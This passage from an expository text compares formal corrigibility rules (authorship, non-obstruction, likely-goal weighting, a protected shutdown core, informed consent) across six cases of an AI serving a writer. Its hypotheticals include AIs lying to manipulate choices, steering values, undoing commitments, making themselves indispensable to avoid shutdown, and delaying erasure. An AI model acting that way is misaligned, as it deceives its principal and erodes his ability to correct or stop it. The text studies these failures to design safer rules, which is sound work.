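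People still say no to some questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, but only 3% of permission prompts. Plans may contain more to object to, but they also let users judge whether the agent has understood the job. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.19 bits of information when 97% of answers are "yes", and at most 0.96 bits when 39% are "no". In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said an agent should check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% said it should do so when instructions were ambiguous.

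A person who approves everything is undecided in a different way from one who can't choose a publisher. His AI has a record of a hundred decisions, but he made very few of them, because he approved most of the prompts without reading them. If the AI's model of him assumes that he reads each prompt, the AI will overestimate how much control he is exercising and keep asking.

Heitzig and Potham's approach could correct this with a model in which a person's attention wears out. An AI that doesn't value his later power would then stop asking. An AI that does value it has a worse incentive, because it gains from a pending question only while he might really give either answer. It would do better to replace the routine prompt with a question that reopens the decision, such as whether he has reconsidered the publisher he turned down.

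## Rules for telling wanted from unwanted closing of options

A question about the publisher he turned down helps a writer who chose in haste, but it only annoys one who chose after a month's thought. To treat the two differently, an AI needs a rule that separates the options a principal wants to close from those he doesn't. Six cases can test such a rule:

1. *Final sale.* After comparing offers for a month, the writer tells his AI to file the third publisher's contract, which nobody can undo.
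2. *Mistaken deletion.* He tells the AI to delete a folder of old drafts, forgetting that it also holds the only copy of his new novel.
3. *Binding promise.* He borrows money and pledges his royalties to the lender. The AI handles his mail and could get the payments redirected.
4. *Destruction.* He orders the AI to erase itself for good.
5. *Giving up control.* He orders the AI to ignore every later order from him, including orders to stop.
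6. *Manipulated choice.* The AI has told him, falsely, that three of the four publishers are nearly bankrupt. He believes it and orders the AI to file the second publisher's contract, although he would otherwise have chosen the third.

The AI should file the third contract, warn the writer before deleting anything, help him make the promise and not undo it unless he asks, and erase itself when told to. If he chose a contract because the AI lied to him, the AI should not file it. People can reasonably disagree about whether the AI should obey an order from him that would give up his control over it. If it obeys and the order was a mistake, he can't correct it. This analysis treats refusal as the right answer, even though it may block something he really wants.

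### Closings that nobody ordered

The simplest rule is about authorship. The AI loses points for closing an option only if nobody told it to:

$$\text{penalty}(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the principal ordered } a \\ \beta\, L(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$L(a)$ is the loss of options from action $a$, and $\beta$ is the weight on that loss. Filing the writer's contract had a loss of 0.74 under relative reachability, and the authorship rule removes the penalty for that loss if he ordered the filing.

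This rule resembles how people usually judge someone who acts for them. It doesn't require a theory of what the principal values, and anyone can check the record for an order. It also leaves responsibility with the person who gave the order. Potham and Harms take a similar view in short stories they wrote to teach language models what corrigibility means. In one, the principal tells the AI to kill a burglar. The AI warns him that he couldn't correct this afterwards and suggests disabling the man instead. The principal says he understands and still wants the burglar killed, and the AI obeys. Potham and Harms count this as corrigible and acknowledge that such an AI will sometimes act immorally on orders.

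Under the authorship rule, the AI files the third contract, helps with the promise and erases itself. It doesn't redirect the royalties without being asked, as long as the penalty also covers the lender's losses. But it deletes the folder with the novel in it, because the writer ordered it to.

A principal may order an act without realizing what he will lose by it. In another of Potham and Harms's stories, an AI asks careful questions about how to tidy a house but still throws away a crumpled page that turns out to be the principal's notes. He gets the page back because the AI was starting with reversible steps, such as using a bin instead of an incinerator. Similarly, the AI could save the novel by moving the folder to a place from which the writer could recover it. A designer could also exempt only the losses the principal knew about, but the rule would then depend on what he understood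 as well as on what he ordered.

The authorship rule also lets the writer give up control, and it fails badly on the manipulated choice. Suppose the AI earns one point for filing a contract, and $\beta$ is 2. If it files without an order, the 1.48 penalty leaves it with −0.48, so it does better to do nothing. If it first gets the writer to give the order, it earns the full point. At $\beta = 0.5$, an order would be worth only 0.37 points to it. Raising $\beta$ to prevent unauthorized acts therefore gives the AI more reason to talk its principal into authorizing them.

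### No worse off than without the AI

Alex Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, proposed a different test in 2020 under the name *non-obstruction*. For every goal $g$ in some set $G$,

$$V_g(\text{on}) \ge V_g(\text{off})$$

$V_g(\text{on})$ is how well the person would do if $g$ were his goal and the AI were on. $V_g(\text{off})$ is how well he would do by himself over a reasonable period, such as a year. Both values depend on how he would actually act, including his mistakes. Turner meant this as a way of thinking about AIs, not as an objective for an AI to maximize.

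The set has to leave out some goals, because any AI obstructs the goal that nobody should ever switch on an AI. But if the designer leaves out too many goals, the AI may obstruct one that somebody turns out to have.

An AI that filed whichever contract the writer ordered would satisfy non-obstruction, because he would order the third contract only if he wanted it. An AI that blocked the sale would violate it whenever he could have posted the contract himself. An AI that did nothing would also satisfy it, because non-obstruction forbids interference but doesn't require help. The designer therefore has to give the AI a separate reason to carry out orders.

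The inequality also gives the right result for the binding promise. One of the writer's possible goals is to see the lender repaid. Without the AI, the pledge would have ensured this, so an AI that redirected the royalties unasked would leave him worse off for that goal. A gain for another goal, such as keeping the money, can't make up for the loss, because the inequality has to hold for each goal separately.

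Whether the AI must stop the mistaken deletion depends on what the writer would have done alone. Suppose he gives an order like this by mistake 2% of the time, but would notice half of those mistakes if he deleted the files by hand. An AI that obeyed at once would double his chance of losing the novel, from 1% to 2%, and so would obstruct him. If he would have missed every mistake himself, the same AI would not obstruct him, because his chance of losing the novel would be 2% either way.

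### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned non-obstruction into a formal property of an AI that a person may ask to shut down. They write $H = 0$ when he asks and $S = 0$ when the AI and any systems it has created have shut down. Their comparison is with the AI shutting down, whereas Turner compares with never having switched it on. The AI's policy $\pi$ is non-obstructive if

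$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$$

for each set of values $U$ that the person might come to have, along with the changes in his behavior that would go with them.

Carey and Everitt prove that this is equivalent to two conditions, as long as the person's change of mind doesn't make him less watchful. The first is *obedience*, written $P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \text{do}(H=0)) = 1$, which means that the AI would shut down if he asked, even in situations where he never would. The second is that the AI keeps him *vigilant*, meaning that he asks for shutdown whenever he would be better off with it, given what he knows.

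An AI could meet both conditions by making itself indispensable. Suppose the writer's AI moves all his contracts and accounts into a system that only it can operate. If keeping the AI leaves him 10 units worse off than never having had it, and shutting it down leaves him 50 units worse off, he won't ask it to shut down however vigilant he is. Carey and Everitt therefore add *caution*, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$, which means he can always shut the AI down without falling below some neutral level. They prove that an AI meeting all three conditions benefits the person, or at least does him no harm on average.

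Non-obstruction handles the order to destroy the AI much better than goal-attainment power, which counts the end of the AI's help as a loss to the person. Non-obstruction compares having the AI with not having it, so removing the AI can't count as a loss. The strict form also gives the right answer on the order to give up control, which is to refuse. An AI that carried out that order would no longer obey the writer, and would obstruct him if he later changed his mind. If it refused, he could still shut it down.

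The manipulated choice is harder because non-obstruction is a test of the AI's overall effect. If the AI's other work is worth 30 to the writer and its lie about the publishers leaves him 20 worse off, he is still 10 better off with the AI. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A designer could apply the test to each decision separately, and the lie would then fail. But if a publisher's agent had told the lie instead, the writer would have believed it with or without the AI, so the test would not require the AI to warn him.

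Judging each decision separately would also make non-obstruction stricter, and the rule already excludes some good advice. Suppose the writer doesn't yet know whether he wants to publish quickly or reach many readers. His current plan is the best possible for speed but would get him only 40% of the readers he could reach. The AI knows of a plan that would achieve 99% on speed and 80% on readers. If he would adopt that plan on hearing of it, non-obstruction bars the AI from mentioning it, because he would do slightly worse if speed turned out to be his goal. Turner accepted that the rule needs a small tolerance, and 2% would be enough to allow this advice.

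The AI would also have to know the person's true values to check vigilance and caution. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this problem and add that an AI with that knowledge could act on it directly, so the person's instructions would be of little use. They suggest attainable utility preservation and the future-task bonus as approximations to caution. But an AI using these measures scores the writer's own contract as a loss, so it could pass the test for shutdown and still resist the sale.

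### Giving more weight to likely goals

Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI could replace the plain sum over possible goals in their measure with an average weighted by how likely each goal is:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} p(g \mid e)\; C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

Here $e$ is the evidence so far, including the person's orders, and $C_h^g(s)$ is still the discounted probability that he attains goal $g$. The AI starts out not knowing the person's goals and updates the weights as it learns. Designers could set how fast it learns and forgets, and so choose how much it protects options and how much it serves its best guess at the person's goals.

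The case for this rule is that it directly addresses the original complaint. A firm decision is evidence of what the person wants, and once that evidence is strong enough, options the person doesn't want hardly affect the score.

The AI still has some reason to delay. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.9 to the third contract, 0.02 to staying unsigned, and the remaining 0.08 to the other contracts. Filing lowers the writer's score from about −0.03 to −0.15 bits, because there is still a 10% chance that he wants something else. If time continues after the signature and both discount factors are 0.99, the AI scores best by waiting four periods before filing, compared with dozens of periods under equal weights. If the AI is 99% sure of the third contract, it files at once.

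The rule also works well on the mistaken deletion. Suppose the AI thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the writer wants his new novel gone, and he gives such an order by mistake 1% of the time. After the order, the probability that he means it is still only

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%$$

so the AI holds off. If it then tells him that the folder contains the novel and he confirms the order, with the same chance of error, the probability rises to 91%. Unlike the authorship rule, this one gives the AI a reason to warn him, and it lets a writer who really wants to destroy his work do so after one question. This depends on the starting figure. If the AI had put the chance at one in a million, a single confirmation would leave it only 1% sure, and he would have to keep insisting.

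The AI's confidence in its model of what the writer wants causes more trouble with the promise. A commitment has to hold even when the person's goals change, but this AI adapts to every change. The lender took the pledge of royalties because the writer might later want to keep the money. If he does, the AI learns that his goals have changed, gives more weight to keeping the money, and has a reason to redirect the royalties before he asks.

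When the principal orders something destroyed, the AI obeys only if it believes he means it. Carey and Everitt point out that AIs designed to learn a person's values may ignore his instructions if he isn't fully rational or if they began with wrong assumptions about him. In one of their examples, a chatbot's user may or may not want to keep talking. The chatbot manipulates what he says and then does the opposite, but because it has worked out his real wishes, it stops exactly when he would want it to. This serves him well as long as the chatbot judges his wishes correctly. But if he wants the chatbot to do as he says, he would be better off shutting it down.

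In the example of the order to give up control, suppose the AI gives a weight of 0.99 to goals it already serves and 0.01 to goals for which the writer would have to correct it. If he could never correct it again, his score would fall by only 0.014 bits. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it would fall by 0.74 bits. So the surer the AI is of what he wants, the less value it places on his power to correct it, even when it is wrong and he most needs that power.

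In the manipulated case, the AI takes the writer's order as evidence that he wants the second publisher, even though its own lies produced the order. It may also gain by lying. If he is equally likely to want any of four contracts, filing one leaves him with a score of $\log_2 0.25 = -2$ bits. If the AI first makes him certain to want one of them, filing that contract leaves him with a score of 0. Scoring the future with today's weights would remove this incentive to lie, but the AI would then also ignore any real change of mind.

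### Protecting only the power to stop and correct

Another approach is to give up on guarding the principal's options in general. The AI follows orders, whatever they close, subject to one condition:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \text{do}(H=0)) = 1$$

$R$ is the reward for carrying out orders. A similar condition would cover orders to change the AI. Carey and Everitt proposed an algorithm of this form that requires vigilance and caution as well as obedience. The version here requires only obedience, which they note doesn't depend on what the person values.

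*Simplifying Corrigibility*, a reply to Harms's series, gives some support to such a small core. It argues that researchers should reduce corrigibility to the simplest possible problem and solve that, instead of collecting every property a safe AI ought to have. A small core also seems right because some losses are more serious than others. Signing with the wrong publisher leaves the writer with one bad contract, but if he can no longer stop or correct the AI, every later mistake it makes may be permanent.

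The core has to take priority over the AI's other goals. Nayebi observes that common training methods combine all norms into a single learned score, which doesn't guarantee that the AI will obey the off switch when doing so conflicts with its task. Designers should also avoid adding up the principal's power over the AI across time, because erasing the AI would then count as a loss to every later principal. If the core instead applies only while the AI is running, it doesn't count against destroying the AI, since an AI that no longer exists can't disobey.

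Some evidence suggests that this narrower aim is achievable. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows how to turn an ordinary goal into one that gives the AI no incentive to resist shutdown or correction. During training, the AI is scored on how well each action would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any update, so accepting an update does not lower its score. According to the ICML 2026 version of the paper, systems trained this way accepted shutdown and goal changes in simple navigation puzzles and in code-writing tests with language models, and still performed well when no update came.

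An AI that doesn't resist correction may still fail to keep correction possible. Carey and Everitt describe this problem in an older method called *utility indifference*, which gives the AI a compensating reward if someone shuts it down. The AI then has no reason to prevent shutdown, but it also has no reason to maintain a button used only for shutdown, or to ensure that the systems it builds will stop when it does. A variant called *causal indifference* partly solves this problem by having the AI prepare for a shutdown order without trying to make one more or less likely. "Shutdown" also needs a definition, because cutting the power to an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off an AI that has passed its work to other systems might achieve little.

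With a protected core, the AI files the third contract, leaves the promise alone and erases itself. Potham and Harms's stories suggest how it might handle the details of stopping. An AI that is ordered to shut down while painting a car asks whether to put the paint away first. Another AI gets the order from one member of a group that shares control of it. It alerts the other members, asks once whether that member is sure, and then shuts down, even though that member may be acting against the others.

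But the AI also deletes the novel and files the contract that the writer chose because it lied to him, since neither act affects his power to stop or correct the AI. The protection covers only lies that would keep him from using that power.

The AI's refusal to let a principal give up control over it has a real drawback, because some principals may have an excellent reason to do so. One might expect kidnappers to force orders out of him and want the AI to ignore him for a week. The writer who wants to hold out for a better price may also have a good reason. The AI could still help such a person by requiring a second person's agreement before it acts on an order to transfer money or change a price. The principal would lose some power but could still stop the AI.

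Potham and Harms make a similar distinction when several people are involved. In one story, a principal tells his AI to accept his friend Harry as a second principal. The AI warns that this seems a very bad idea, makes sure he means it, and obeys. In another, the group controlling an AI tells it to stop listening to one member. It refuses unless every member agrees and understands what will follow. Adding Harry reduces the original principal's control but doesn't end it, whereas the excluded member would lose the means to reverse the decision. But if unanimous, informed agreement is enough for a group, a lone principal who understands the risk could presumably give up his power too, and an AI with a strict core would still refuse him.

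### Did he know, and did he mean it?

That condition of agreement and understanding suggests requiring informed consent for every final choice. The AI would close an option only if the principal understands what he will lose, has confirmed the order, and would have chosen differently if his values had been different. The last requirement tests for manipulation. In Turner's example, a person asks an AI which shoes to buy. If he would end up with blue shoes whatever he liked to begin with, the AI has probably manipulated him.

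Write $c(v)$ for the choice the writer would make if he had values $v$, after everything the AI has told him. The test requires

$$c(v') \neq c(v) \quad \text{for values } v' \text{ that favor a different option}$$

The restriction to values that favor a different option matters because, if three of the four publishers really were frauds, he would choose the honest one whatever his taste, and nobody would have manipulated him.

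Of these rules, consent comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by a free decision. It doesn't count a closed option as a loss if the person knowingly closed it, whether or not the AI approves. The writer can sell his rights or pledge his royalties, but the AI stops him from deleting the folder because he doesn't know his novel is in it. To find out whether he knows, the AI only has to show him the contents and see whether he is surprised. But his confirmation is unreliable if he isn't paying attention, and after fifty similar prompts he may not notice the novel's title.

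In principle, the test also detects the manipulated choice. With four equally likely tastes and no lies, the writer's choice would carry 2 bits of information about his taste. Once he believes the lie that three publishers are nearly bankrupt, he signs with the second publisher whatever his taste, and his choice carries no information about it.

An AI could pass the test and still manipulate the writer. Suppose it lied about both publishers, so that a writer who would have liked the first chose the second, and one who would have liked the second chose the first. His choice would still depend on his values, but he would always get the wrong publisher. The designer could require that the choice suit his values, but then the AI must know those values, which is the difficulty Carey and Everitt found with vigilance.

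The AI could also change the writer's values. If it spends a year persuading him to care only about prestige, his choice of the most prestigious publisher will fit his values. A rule against changing his values at all would stop the AI from discussing philosophy with him, the defect Harms admitted in his own formula. One commenter in the online discussion of that formula suggested allowing the AI as much influence on his values as it would have if it carried out the order in an ordinary way. Nobody has worked out how to measure that amount, and an AI might use all of it on a single change that suits it.

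The principal's later approval can't replace the test. In one of Potham and Harms's stories, the principal gets drunk every Friday. The AI could secretly give him a drug that removes his desire to drink, and it expects he would later be glad. Instead, it tells him its concerns and offers him the drug, and he refuses. An AI that can change what a person wants can also produce his later approval, so that approval proves little.

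Consent is a poor rule for orders about the AI itself. If the writer understands and confirms an order to give up control, the AI obeys, and he can't take it back. If he orders the AI destroyed, it must first establish that he is well informed and free from manipulation. This gives it an excuse to keep running while it checks, and it may conclude that whoever warned him about it was manipulating him.

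### Comparing and combining the rules

The table is this reference's own analysis. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the answers given with the six cases.

| Case | Authorship | Non-obstruction | Likely goals | Protected core | Informed consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final sale | Right | Allows it, but also allows the AI not to help | Right, after a delay if the AI is unsure | Right | Right |
| Mistaken deletion | Wrong: deletes the novel | Depends on how careful he would be alone | Right, if the AI judges him well | Wrong: deletes the novel | Right, if he reads the warning |
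| Binding promise | Right | Right | Wrong: may undo it when his wishes change | Right | Right |
| Destruction | Right | Right | Unreliable: depends on the AI's view of him | Right | Unreliable: the check can delay it |
| Giving up control | Wrong: obeys | Right in the strict form | Unreliable: a confident AI may obey | Right, but costly if he means it | Wrong: obeys |
| Manipulated choice | Wrong, and rewards the AI for it | Misses harm that other help outweighs | Wrong: counts the order as evidence | Wrong: files the contract | Right in principle, but no working test exists |

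For the binding promise, the table assumes that the writer doesn't order the AI to break it. If he did, an AI that follows orders might well obey, so the lender still needs protection that doesn't depend on the AI.

A protected core and informed consent cover most of each other's failures, because they apply to different kinds of order. The core deals correctly with destruction and giving up control, where consent is weak. Consent deals with the sale, the deletion and the promise, including the deletion that the core would let through. They conflict only over orders about the AI itself, and a designer can settle that by ranking the core first:

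1. If the principal orders the AI to stop or change, it obeys, asking at most how to do so safely.
2. If an order would end his power to stop or correct the AI, it refuses and offers a less drastic arrangement.
3. If an order would permanently close some other option, the AI shows him what he will lose, asks once and obeys.
4. If nobody has ordered the closing, the AI counts it as a loss.

The last step is the authorship rule, which is much safer here because an order no longer justifies every closing of options. This procedure gives the right answer in the first five cases, provided the writer reads the warning about his novel. It still allows the manipulated choice if the person believes the AI's lies when confirming it.

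A protected core can also be combined with evidence about the writer's goals. The AI can use that evidence to judge which orders look like slips, so it doesn't have to ask him about every file, and the core limits the damage if it has misjudged him. This works only if the core is a fixed condition. If it were one more term in the weighted sum, it would matter less as the AI became more confident. The AI's view of his goals should also affect only whether it asks, not whether it obeys his answer. Otherwise, a confident AI would have little reason to accept an answer it didn't expect.

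A rule based on authorship is hard to combine with one based on likely goals. Under the first, the writer's order settles whether he wants an option closed, while under the second, the AI treats the order as evidence of what he wants. A designer has to decide which rule prevails when the writer insists on something out of character. Letting the order prevail after one clear warning seems better, since the AI can't tell whether the writer has changed his mind or its model of him is wrong.

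Authorship and the protected core are the easiest pair of rules to build, because neither requires knowledge of the principal's values. Both fail on the mistaken deletion and the manipulated choice, so combining them doesn't help in those cases. A single warning fixes most of the problem with mistaken deletion. For manipulated choices, non-obstruction can help as a test that outsiders apply to each decision in the AI's record. If writers with very different tastes all sign with the same publisher after consulting the same AI, someone should investigate the reason.

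Carey and Everitt suggest several ways to keep a person vigilant that would also help with consent. Other AIs could argue for and against a plan in front of him, the AI could be trained to spell out the consequences, and researchers could inspect its internal workings to detect lies. Any of these might have exposed the false claim about the publishers, and checking the publishers' accounts would have exposed it too. These checks would help less if the AI told the writer only true things but chose which ones he heard.
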